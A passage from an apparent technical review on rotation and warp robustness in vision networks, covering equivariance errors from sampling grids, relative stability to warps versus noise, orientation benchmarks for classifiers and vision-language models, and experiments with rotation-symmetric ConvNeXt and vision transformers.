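With a 3 × 3 filter and a stride of 2, the usual ImageNet width of 224 pixels leaves a remainder of 1, while a width of 225 leaves none. *Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (2017) had already given an equivalent condition, and *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) noted that two standard networks in its CIFAR-10 experiments were only approximately equivariant for this reason.

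Edixhoven and colleagues showed this effect with a small network designed to be invariant to quarter turns. They trained it to tell a picture from its rotated copy, which would be impossible if the network were truly invariant. It succeeded perfectly with a picture 32 pixels wide but failed with one 33 pixels wide.

Networks also learn to use this loophole without being explicitly trained to. In a rotation-equivariant ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the equivariance error of the last stage rose during training until it was larger than with random starting weights. ImageNet pictures are mostly upright, so orientation can help identify an object. But Edixhoven and colleagues found that a network also learned to break its symmetry on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue whose orientation is arbitrary, which they could not explain.

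They then chose image sizes that made otherwise similar networks either exactly or approximately equivariant. The table compares the networks' accuracy on the ordinary test pictures with their average accuracy over all four quarter turns.

| Dataset and test | Standard network | Approximately equivariant | Exactly equivariant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
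| CIFAR-10, four quarter turns | 52.7% | 79.2% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 70.0% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet, four quarter turns | 48.1% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| PatchCamelyon, ordinary | 85.4% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| PatchCamelyon, four quarter turns | 82.4% | 86.7% | 87.4% |

An error of one pixel in the sampling grid lowered accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 pictures by 14 points. A developer who checks only ordinary accuracy would miss this drop, because the approximate network scores slightly higher on that measure. The drop is small on PatchCamelyon, where the training pictures already show tissue at every angle.

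When an image is rotated by an angle between quarter turns, interpolation changes the pixel values. If a single bright pixel of value 1 lands exactly between four grid points, bilinear interpolation turns it into four pixels of value 1/4. The sum is still 1, but the sum of squares falls from 1 to 1/4, so a filter followed by a nonlinearity can respond differently. Edixhoven and colleagues found that copying the nearest pixel instead of using bilinear interpolation also affected accuracy. In both training and testing, they blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, because the corners would otherwise reveal the rotation.

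Exact equivariance to quarter turns still helped at other angles. Edixhoven and colleagues trained networks on digits tilted by an average of about 45°, with a standard deviation of 20°, and tested them at all angles. The exactly equivariant network was nearly invariant to rotation, while the others lost much of their accuracy at angles missing from the training set. For the exactly equivariant network, a digit at 45° also serves as an example at 135°, 225° and 315°, so the training set covers most angles.

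*What DINO saw* (March 2026) shows that a current transformer, DINOv2, can handle shifts much better than rotations. The test transforms a photograph, computes its features, moves them back into place and labels every region using a linear layer trained on untransformed pictures. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.762 without a transformation, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. A version without position encodings scored 0.436 after the quarter turn, so the encodings can't be the main cause of the drop.

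### Pooling, smooth filters and warps

Designers long assumed that pooling layers make convolutional networks stable to warps. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* by warping images at random and measuring how much each layer's output changed. For ImageNet, they placed a 5 × 5 grid of control points on the image, moved each point by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and smoothly interpolated the displacement between points. They divided the change in a layer's output by the typical difference between its outputs for two unrelated images.

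Before training, networks with pooling were more stable than networks without it. Training made the networks with pooling less stable and those without it more stable, until the two had almost the same stability at every layer. This suggests that pooling initially removes information about position that the task needs.

Networks without pooling can achieve the same effect with smooth filters. A filter whose neighbouring weights are similar acts much like a blur followed by a coarser filter, so its output changes little when a feature moves by a pixel. Ruderman and colleagues found that smoothing the random starting filters made a network more stable before any training. They also built artificial tasks in which each class consisted of warped copies of one digit, and networks learned smoother filters when the warps were stronger.

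Stability also depends on the training labels. Ruderman and colleagues found that networks trained on the real CIFAR-10 labels reached the same pattern of stability despite their different pooling layers, but networks trained on random labels did not.

### Stability relative to noise

Petrini and colleagues asked whether stability to warps goes together with accuracy. They objected that earlier shift tests either cropped the picture, which no smooth warp does, or produced pictures unlike the training data. Their own warps displace the point (u, v) horizontally by

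τ_u(u, v) = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

with a similar, independent sum for the vertical displacement. The coefficients C_ij are random, and the sum includes only terms with i² + j² ≤ c², so a small c gives a smooth warp. The sines are zero at the border, which keeps the frame in place. Petrini and colleagues set the strength so that points near the centre typically move by one pixel.

They compare the effect of a warp τ with that of random noise η that changes the pixels by the same Euclidean distance:

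R_f = average of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / average of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

This ratio, the relative stability R_f, is low when the network responds much less to warps than to noise. In strong networks, R_f was close to 1 before training and generally between 0.01 and 0.1 afterwards. It rose with training in a fully connected network. In LeNet, an early convolutional network, it fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

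Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was approximately 0.2√R_f, so an R_f of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 6% and an R_f of 0.01 to about 2%. The correlation between the logarithms of R_f and test error was 0.97. R_f predicted the error better than depth or the presence of shortcut connections. R_f began to fall only when the training set reached about 1,000 images, and it kept falling as the set grew.

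A low R_f does not necessarily mean that a network is insensitive to warps. If the average effect of a warp stays at 0.02 during training while the effect of noise rises from 0.02 to 0.5, R_f falls from 1 to 0.04. Petrini and colleagues observed something similar. With more training data, sensitivity to noise always rose in their experiments, but sensitivity to warps rose in some cases and fell in others. Neither sensitivity alone tracked the error nearly as well as the ratio.

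An accurate network may have to change its output sharply near the boundary between two classes, which would make it more sensitive to input changes in general. A network that ignores warps can learn where these sharp changes belong from fewer examples.

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) investigated how networks lower R_f in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*. A network can average over neighbouring positions (spatial pooling) or combine channels whose filters are rotated or stretched versions of one another (channel pooling). To separate the two, Tomasini and colleagues randomly rewired the connections between channels but kept every filter unchanged, which destroys channel pooling and leaves spatial pooling intact. R_f still fell from layer to layer, but less than before the rewiring, so the networks had been using both.

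Spatial pooling can also explain the growing sensitivity to noise. Two noise values of +1 and −1 average to zero, but after a ReLU they become 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. The noise therefore builds up with each round of pooling instead of cancelling. For a simplified task in which a network judges whether two bright pixels are close together, Tomasini and colleagues calculated that sensitivity to noise grows in proportion to the area of the image that a unit covers. Sensitivity to small displacements falls with that area, and falls faster without strides.

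### Typical warps and harmful warps

A network can be very stable on average and still fail almost completely under attack. Petrini and colleagues measured a low R_f for ImageNet networks including ResNet-101, yet the warp attack ADef made a ResNet-101 misclassify nearly every picture it had originally classified correctly.

The number of ways to warp a picture explains much of the gap between random and worst-case warps. In ADef's estimate, each displacement adds a term to the change in a score. An attacker can choose the displacements so that all the terms have the same sign, whereas in a random warp they mostly cancel. With n independent displacements, a typical random warp changes the score about 1/√n times as much as the worst warp of the same overall size. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 100,352 horizontal and vertical displacements, so the worst warp would change the score about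 317 times as much as a typical random one.

The factor is much smaller for smooth warps. With c = 3, the formula of Petrini and colleagues leaves only eight random coefficients, so the factor is √8, or about 2.8. This fits the earlier result that ADef succeeded less often when a wide filter smoothed its warps. Average stability is therefore more informative about smooth warps than about jitter along edges, but it doesn't guarantee stability for a particular picture, even when the warp is smooth. Neither Ruderman and colleagues nor Petrini and colleagues searched for the worst warp.

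### Whether stability causes accuracy

The correlations between stability and accuracy come from comparing networks that differ in many other ways. The 410 models of Gruver and colleagues vary in size, training data and training recipe, and any of these could improve both stability and accuracy. Mixup and CutMix were associated with better equivariance even though neither is designed to improve it, which suggests that this happens.

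A better test changes only the stability of a single design. In such tests, more stability does not reliably improve accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Blurred pooling made ImageNet networks both more consistent and more accurate, while the alias-free ConvNeXt gained consistency but lost some accuracy. In the experiment by Edixhoven and colleagues, exact equivariance lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points and made almost no difference on ImageNet.

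Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, offer an explanation in which insensitivity to small movements and accurate classification do not cause each other. They generate artificial data in which a class consists of parts, each part consists of smaller parts, and so on, with empty space between the informative pieces. Moving a piece slightly within the empty space does not change the class. Convolutional networks became insensitive to such movements at exactly the point where they learned the hierarchy of parts, which they also needed to classify the data well.

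## How released models handle unusual orientations

Small shifts and warps move a picture's content by a few pixels. The picture changes more when a photograph is turned sideways, or when the object itself is in an unusual position, such as an overturned car with its underside showing. Researchers usually test released models on such pictures without training them further.

Many phones store a portrait photograph sideways and add a tag that records how to turn it. *Which Way Is Up?* (Shi and Gong, 2026) tested five models that reconstruct 3D scenes from sets of photographs. The official software for four of them ignores the tag, so a photograph that looks upright on a screen reaches the model sideways. When three of twelve photographs were sideways, all five models estimated camera positions less accurately, and their scores fell by 0.03 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

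### Objects in unusual poses

In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rendered three-dimensional objects at many angles and found that the convolutional networks Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 misclassified most of the poses. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023), Abbas and Deny repeated the test with 38 newer networks, including vision transformers. They rotated 17 objects about one axis at a time against different backgrounds, producing 27,540 images. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 points lower than on views within 10° of upright, with an average drop of 29.5 points.

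For most networks, rotating the object in the image plane reduced accuracy almost as much as rotating it in depth. This is surprising because only rotation in depth can hide the features that identify an object. A jeep seen from below could be almost any car, so some errors under depth rotation come from the view rather than the network. Accuracy under depth rotation was lowest at 90°.

The background also affected accuracy. The weaker networks did better when only the object turned and worse when only the background turned, so they had evidently been using the background as a clue. The best networks did better when the whole picture turned, and better still on unusual poses when Abbas and Deny removed the natural background.

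Networks did worse when changes were combined. Accuracy dropped by 24.5 to 78.2 points when objects were both resized and turned about all three axes. For most networks, multiplying the accuracies for each change alone predicted the combined accuracy well. For example, a network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 90% of resized ones should be right on about 72% of objects with both changes.

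The drops were much smaller on real footage. On frames from videos people took while walking around everyday objects, the networks scored on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary test photographs, and four networks trained on very large datasets scored nearly the same on both. Someone walking around a chair rarely films it from below, so the rendered poses are more extreme than most views a camera records.

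### Pose compared with other changes

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) measured how much pose matters relative to other factors. They rendered more than 7 million pictures of 2,700 objects in 54 categories, varying pose, position, size, lighting colour and background separately and together. For eleven pretrained models, they trained either a new final layer or the whole network on objects mostly in a standard setting. They then tested the models on new objects, changing one factor at a time.

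| Average drop in accuracy, in points | New final layer only | Whole network retrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Lighting colour | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Retraining the whole network raised accuracy in the standard setting from 72.3% to 82.7% but increased the drop for pose. Because of this extra training, the table does not describe the models exactly as released. But CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, can classify without such training, and its drops were comparable when it did.

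Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that changes in position and lighting colour do little harm because routine augmentation can imitate them by shifting or recolouring a picture. Augmentation of this kind cannot show the other side of an object. Training on varied poses did help, but when only some classes appeared in varied poses, the benefit extended only to very similar classes. Perin and Deny found the same problem with rotated digits.

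A model that starts from a low score can lose few points but a large share of its correct answers. With a new final layer, MAE, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of pictures, lost 13.8 points from changes in pose, the least of any model. But it started at 21.1%, so it lost about 65% of its correct answers. CLIP started at 72.2% and lost 42.4 points, or about 59% of its correct answers.

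### People with unlimited and limited time

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same choice between two names for a rendered object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some participants saw each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds before a flickering noise pattern replaced it. Later they saw the pictures again without a time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

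| | Upright | Unusual pose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The choice of pictures favoured people. Nearly half of the unusual poses were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified, and for these the wrong option was the label EfficientNet had given. On the remaining unusual poses, the five classifiers averaged 80.0% and people were still almost perfect, so a gap remains, but it is smaller than the one in the table.

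When people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, they scored about as low as the classifiers but got different pictures wrong. All five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, while most people got it right. The classifiers also recognized a jellyfish in an unusual pose that most people got wrong. The classifiers' errors were more similar to one another than to people's. Ollikka and colleagues think people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on details, but they base this on looking at examples and did not vary structure and detail separately.

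People clearly use the extra time, but an ordinary classifier can't, because it performs the same fixed computation on every picture. Gemini 1.5 Flash nevertheless matched people on this test in 2024.

### Naming a rotation

Several recent benchmarks test whether vision-language models can tell how a picture has been turned. This ability is different from robustness to rotation, and full invariance would prevent a good score. If a model's internal representation Φ satisfies Φ(gx) = Φ(x) for every quarter turn g, all later steps receive the same input for all four orientations of a picture. The model must then give the same answer each time, so it can be right on only one of the four. An equivariant representation avoids this conflict because one later step can extract the orientation from it while another ignores the orientation and identifies the object.

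For *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) collected 350 photographs with a recognisable upright position and asked models whether each was rotated 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° counterclockwise. The table gives accuracy on a subset of 50 less obvious photographs, with no extra help in the prompt.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
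| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The three people who provided the human baseline also decided which doubtful photographs to keep, but they rejected only two, so their choices can hardly explain the gap.

The models had the most trouble telling the two sideways positions apart. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o only for the direction of a quarter turn, it answered "counterclockwise" for 248 of 300 pictures turned counterclockwise and for 259 of 300 turned clockwise, so its answer barely depended on the actual direction.

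Software can work around this without requiring the model to tell left from right. It turns the picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asks the model for the orientation each time, subtracts the added turn and takes the most common result. Whatever the starting position, one of the four copies is upright and another is upside down, and GPT-4o usually recognises both. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 88% at 90° and from 21% to 86% at 270°, but fell by one point at 0° and by five at 180°. The method takes four runs per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

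Predicting what a picture would show after being turned is even harder. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on strings that are legible either way up, just as a 6 turned upside down reads as a 9. Six of the models read both versions with more than 93% accuracy. Given only the original, the best of the nine predicted the upside-down reading 6% of the time. The high reading scores don't show that these models can read upside-down text, because each turned string is itself an ordinary legible string.

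### Matching pictures under rotation and scaling

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed six vision-language models pairs of pictures and asked whether the second was a rotated copy of the first. In half of the pairs it was, and in the rest it was a rotated copy of something else. They separately tested whether the models could tell if a full-size character and one shrunk to between 10% and 90% of its original size were the same. The pictures included photographs and sketches of seven kinds of object, and 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, most of them rare in training data. Guessing would score 50%.

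| Accuracy | Photographs, turned | Sketches, turned | Printed Latin letters, turned | 50 scripts, turned | Printed Latin letters, shrunk | 50 scripts, shrunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 92.3% | 74.3% | 75.6% | 98.8% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7% | 86.5% | 89.3% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.7% | 57.3% | 52.7% | 54.2% | 99.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.6% | 52.8% | 65.8% | 56.6% | 98.8% | 77.0% |
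| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4% | 52.3% | 51.1% | 50.7% | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 51.0% | 100% | 76.1% |

Five of the six models did worse on rotated sketches than on rotated photographs, and the sixth scored at chance level on both. The two strongest models scored lower still on script characters, but that comparison is less clean because the characters were rotated by 10° to 90°, while the photographs and sketches were rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°.

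Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on familiar content. The scaling results support this well, since every model handled Latin print almost perfectly and lost at least 16 points on the 50 scripts. The rotation results are mixed, since GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on rotated Latin print than on the 50 scripts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 68.3% on rotated handwritten English.

Nearly all the errors on rotated pictures were missed matches. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected every false match among the photographs but accepted only 0.5% of the true ones. The errors seem to come partly from how models interpret the question. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised 85% of true matches in the Malayalam script, up from 34%, and still rejected 91% of the false ones. Other models improved partly because they answered "yes" more often to true and false matches alike.

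When Qiu and colleagues instead asked the six models to name the object in the turned photographs, drawings and paintings, each chose the right name from seven options at least 94.5% of the time. A model can therefore correctly name the dog in a pair of pictures yet fail to match the two. But each pair included the unturned picture, which could have been enough to name the object, so these scores do not measure robustness to rotation.

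### Results from 2026

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests this more directly by asking nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families ordinary questions about altered pictures. Flipping the picture top to bottom lowered their scores on MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, by 10.3 points on average. Only three of 42 other kinds of change, which included rotation, lowered scores more at their strongest setting, and one of those three was an elastic warp. But a flip produces a mirror image and can change the correct answer to a question about what is above what, so not all of the drop is a failure of the models.

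Rotation lowers newer models' scores less in at least one test. In *MultiView-Bench* (2026), which requires models to combine several views, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 25.0% on a three-view task without rotation and 6.0% with a 90° rotation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.0% and 71.5%, respectively. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.0% at 90°, but 59% to 68% at six other angles between 23° and 156°.

Recent models still had difficulty judging the size or direction of a turn. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed models two views of an object on a turntable. GPT-5.4 correctly detected whether the object had turned 97.9% of the time, but correctly classified the turn as small, medium or large only 53.1% of the time. People scored 100% and 88.9%. In three open models, a linear classifier applied to the model's internal values judged the size of the turn more accurately than the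 model's own answers did, so the model had some information about size that it didn't use. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 named the direction of 15° turns correctly in only one condition.

Extra computation sometimes helps models handle unusual orientations, much as extra time helps people. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) uploaded eye-test charts to the chat versions of four model families in use by July 2026 and asked which way each letter E pointed.

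| Accuracy | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

Averages like these can hide a complete failure at one orientation. In fast mode, Claude read every E correctly when all the Es on a chart pointed down, but none when they all pointed up.

### Why the models differ

Scores for released models show which ones handle unusual orientations better, but rarely why. The best network Abbas and Deny tested was a large EfficientNet trained on 300 million images with augmentation that included rotations. It beat SWAG models trained on 3.6 billion images without rotations. Augmentation is a plausible reason, particularly since the EfficientNet was very robust when whole images were rotated, but the SWAG models also differ from it in architecture and training method. A smaller EfficientNet,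 trained with the same method on the same images, did much worse, so size evidently matters too.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of data by comparing models pretrained on 1.2 million images with models of the same design pretrained on 14 million. With a new final layer, the larger dataset reduced the drop for pose from 42.3 to 35.5 points for ResNet-50, but left it at about 53 points for iBOT, a transformer trained without labels. The two ResNet-50s came from different groups with different training recipes, so data was not the only difference between them.

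Among commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash outscored GPT-4o by 13 points on unusual poses, but outsiders cannot determine why because Google and OpenAI have not published the models' training data or full designs. The difference could come from more training pictures of tilted objects, a larger image encoder or something else.

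## Training experiments comparing built-in symmetry with augmentation, pretraining and scale

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown training data and designs by training the models themselves and changing one thing at a time. The experiments below compare networks with a built-in symmetry to ordinary networks that have to learn it from augmentation, pretraining or more data.

### A ConvNeXt built for quarter turns

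Hölzl and colleagues built a quarter-turn version of ConvNeXt-Small. It has as many layers and feature maps as the original but only 8.4 million weights instead of 50.3 million, because it shares weights between orientations. They trained both networks from scratch on nine datasets, with three random seeds for each network and dataset.

They trained one version of the symmetric network with equivariant output and another with invariant output. With the equivariant output, the final classifier can weight the four orientation vectors differently, so the predicted label may change when the picture is rotated. They also trained the ordinary network on pictures rotated at random by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°.

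The table lists the datasets in order of training set size, from about 3,300 pictures to 262,000. The last two columns are for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Ordinary, augmented | Symmetric, invariant output | Symmetric, equivariant output | Ordinary, pretrained | Symmetric (equivariant), pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford Pets | 56.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 95.7 | 94.3 |
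| FGVC-Aircraft | 29.1 | 16.0 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 86.3 | 82.2 |
| Office-Home | 54.7 | 39.9 | 58.4 | 65.8 | 87.8 | 86.5 |
| Caltech-256 | 54.8 | 42.7 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 35.8 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 67.0 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1 | 60.8 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| MINC-2500 (materials) | 64.1 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Food-101 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 85.2 | 84.1 |
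| PCam (tissue) | 83.2 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 84.5 | 81.6 |

Without pretraining, the symmetric network with the equivariant output beat the ordinary one in all 27 paired runs, by 10.26 points on average. Quarter-turn augmentation lowered the ordinary network's score by 7.71 points.

The test pictures were not rotated, so these scores measure how well the networks learn from little data and are almost no evidence of robustness to rotation. Hölzl and colleagues separately measured the share of predictions that stayed the same when they turned the input. It was 66% for the ordinary network, 69% for the symmetric network with the equivariant output, which was the most accurate, and 90% for the augmented network, which was the least accurate. The invariant version of the symmetric network keeps every prediction by construction.

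Hölzl and colleagues advise against heavy rotation augmentation in networks of limited capacity, but their accuracy test could show only its harm, because the test pictures were unrotated. The augmented network also trained for the same number of passes, so it was shown each picture upright about a quarter as often as it would have been without augmentation. Milder augmentation, with turns of up to 30° either way, lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 1.97 points. It lowered the accuracy of the symmetric network with the equivariant output by 1.10 points on average, and raised it on four of the nine datasets.

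### Whether the gain comes from the symmetry

A network with 50 million weights can easily overfit 3,300 pictures, so the symmetric network might have won just by being smaller. Hölzl and colleagues offer three arguments against this explanation. The two output types have the same number of weights but differ by 4.97 points. Rotation augmentation, which should also reduce overfitting, made the ordinary network worse. When they repeated the comparison with ConvNeXt-Atto, a much smaller design, the symmetric version's advantage shrank from 11.84 points to 4.80.

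The third argument can also be read as evidence that part of the original gap came from using an ordinary network too large for its data, since the advantage more than halves when that network is small. None of the three checks compares the symmetric network with an ordinary one that has the same number of weights, which would be the most direct test.

The gain carries over to pictures from other sources. Symmetric networks outperformed non-symmetric ones by 15.26 points when trained on Oxford Pets and tested on a separate collection of dog photographs, and by 1.49 points when trained on SUN397 and tested on another set of scenes.

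A comparison of transformers gave a similar average gain. Hölzl and colleagues adapted REViT to quarter turns and trained it for comparison with CvT-13, a transformer that uses some convolutions. The symmetric network scored higher on all nine datasets, by 10.54 points on average, with less than an eighth as many weights. The two designs also differ in their attention windows, normalisation and number of stages, so less of the gap can be credited to symmetry. On FGVC-Aircraft, the symmetric ConvNeXt gained 27.87 points and the symmetric transformer only 2.60.

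### How the gain changes with more data

The advantage of the symmetric ConvNeXt fell as training sets grew. Hölzl and colleagues fitted the line

gain in points = 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀(N),

where N is the number of training pictures. Each tenfold increase in data removes 9.72 points, and the gain reaches zero near 267,000 pictures.

The break-even point is only a rough estimate because the line is fitted across nine different datasets, which differ in subject matter and other ways besides size. Leaving out FGVC-Aircraft alone reduces the slope from 9.72 to 6.23. Training on increasingly large portions of one dataset would separate the effect of size from that of content. For the transformers, the slope was 6.33 points, and the correlation with dataset size was not statistically significant unless FGVC-Aircraft was left out.

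Pretraining on ImageNet reversed the result. After 30 further passes through each dataset, the symmetric network was 2.84 points behind the ordinary one. Pretraining helped the ordinary network most on the datasets where built-in symmetry had helped most before. Hölzl and colleagues conclude that pretraining can replace the extra data a network needs when it lacks built-in symmetry, and they recommend exact symmetry mainly when fewer than about 100,000 labelled pictures are available.

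That conclusion seems right for the two networks they compared, but the symmetric one had a sixth as many weights, and extra weights are most useful when pretraining on more than a million pictures. A wider symmetric network might have kept up. The fine-tuning may also have suited the symmetric network poorly. On CIFAR-100, it scored 75.7% when trained from scratch but only 62.5% after pretraining, and that dataset alone accounts for almost 30% of the total deficit.

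### Classifiers use orientation

The equivariant output beat the invariant one on every dataset, although the correct label never depends on the picture's orientation. This is probably because most of the photographs are upright, so orientation is a clue to the label. On SUN397, where sky is usually above ground, the invariant version did worse than the ordinary network.

Hölzl and colleagues tested this by editing the trained classifiers. If z₀ to z₃ are the four orientation vectors and W₀ to W₃ the weights that the classifier applies to them, the label scores are

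W₀z₀ + W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + W₃z₃.

Replacing all four sets of weights with their average W̄ changes the scores to W̄(z₀ + z₁ + z₂ + z₃). A quarter turn only reorders the vectors, so the edited classifier can't use orientation. The edit lowered accuracy by 9.19 points in networks trained from scratch and by 4.90 points in pretrained ones.

They did not retrain the edited classifiers, so these figures show how much the trained classifiers rely on orientation. A classifier trained without it would probably lose less. The 4.97-point gap between the two output types is better evidence of how much orientation helps, because each network was trained with its own output type from the start.

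### Accuracy and speed of symmetric transformers

Earlier equivariant networks saved weights but usually not computation. *Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) uses left-right mirror symmetry to save both. Half of the features in its networks stay the same when the picture is mirrored, and the other half change sign. A layer can't mix the two halves, because a feature that should stay the same would then change. With four features going in and four coming out, an ordinary layer needs 16 multiplications, while the symmetric one needs 8, four for each half.

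*Quick ViTs* extends this to all eight rotations and reflections of a square, which cuts the multiplications in a layer by a factor of 5.33. Its main models use symmetric layers only in the first half of the network. The invariant version then converts the features to ones that these rotations and reflections don't change, while the hybrid version continues with ordinary layers, which can break the symmetry. The table gives ImageNet results, including the change in accuracy when the test images are randomly rotated by multiples of 90°. None of the models trained on rotated images.

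| Network | Operations per picture (billions) | Pictures per second | Accuracy | Change on turned pictures (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-H, ordinary | 167.8 | 569 | 84.6% | −12.6 |
| ViT-H, invariant | 104.0 | 657 | 84.7% | 0.0 |
| ViT-H, hybrid | 102.3 | 660 | 85.0% | −13.4 |
| ViT-L, ordinary | 61.9 | 1,421 | 84.2% | −13.4 |
| ViT-L, invariant | 38.5 | 1,618 | 84.0% | 0.0 |
| ViT-L, hybrid | 37.7 | 1,615 | 84.5% | −13.6 |

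Here, unlike in the ConvNeXt study, built-in invariance worked as intended on rotated images and barely lowered accuracy on upright ones. In the largest models of Bökman and colleagues, mirror symmetry gave similar accuracy to ordinary networks, and a fully mirror-symmetric ViT-H scored 84.4% with about half the operations of the ordinary one. Small models did worse with mirror symmetry. ConvNeXt-S scored 76.8% instead of 79.7%, and a small vision transformer failed to train. Bökman and colleagues suspect that these networks had too few weights for training recipes designed for larger ones. This fits the suspicion that the symmetric ConvNeXt of Hölzl and colleagues was too small to benefit fully from ImageNet.

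Too much symmetry can have the same effect. In *Quick ViTs*, a ViT-L with symmetric layers throughout, instead of only in the first half, reached at most 79.5%. But part of the benefit comes from the symmetry and not just from the sparser layers. In a smaller hybrid model, removing the symmetry from the patch step while keeping the same sparse layers lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 82.4%.

Built-in symmetry reduces computing time much less than it reduces the number of operations. The invariant ViT-H needs 38% fewer operations but processes only 15% more pictures per second, and it trains 15% to 21% faster, depending on the training method. A graphics processor has to fetch data from memory before it can compute, and a layer made of small blocks does less computing for each number fetched. This is less of a problem in wider layers. In a speed test of single layers, the symmetric version was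 2.6 times as fast as an ordinary one with 1,024 input channels and 4.6 times as fast with 8,192. The smaller mirror-symmetric ConvNeXt-S ran 19% slower than the ordinary version, although it needs about half the operations.

A network's speed depends on its software as much as on its width. The symmetric ConvNeXt of Hölzl and colleagues needs 37% fewer operations than the ordinary one but at first classified images less than half as fast. After they rearranged its computations and let the compiler search for faster settings, both networks classified about 2,410 images per second.

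Fu and colleagues report a larger gain in accuracy for their equivariant transformers. On ImageNet, a ViT-B with rotation and reflection symmetry scored 80.3% with fewer than half the weights of the ordinary version, which scored 77.2%. But the ordinary ViT-B also scored lower than the smaller ViT-S, which reached 78.2%, and this suggests that the ordinary ViT-B trained badly. ViT-S itself gained only 0.5 points from symmetry. Their Swin transformer gained 1.1 points with rotation symmetry and 0.1 with reflections added. In object detection, the symmetric Swin raised the standard accuracy score from 43.7 to 45.4.

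### Relaxed symmetry

The hybrid networks have relaxed symmetry, meaning that the designer builds in a symmetry but lets the network depart from it. They follow Weiler and Cesa's proposal to require less symmetry in later layers than in early ones. *Quick ViTs* cites work on point clouds by Vadgama and colleagues (2025) as further evidence that breaking a symmetry can help.

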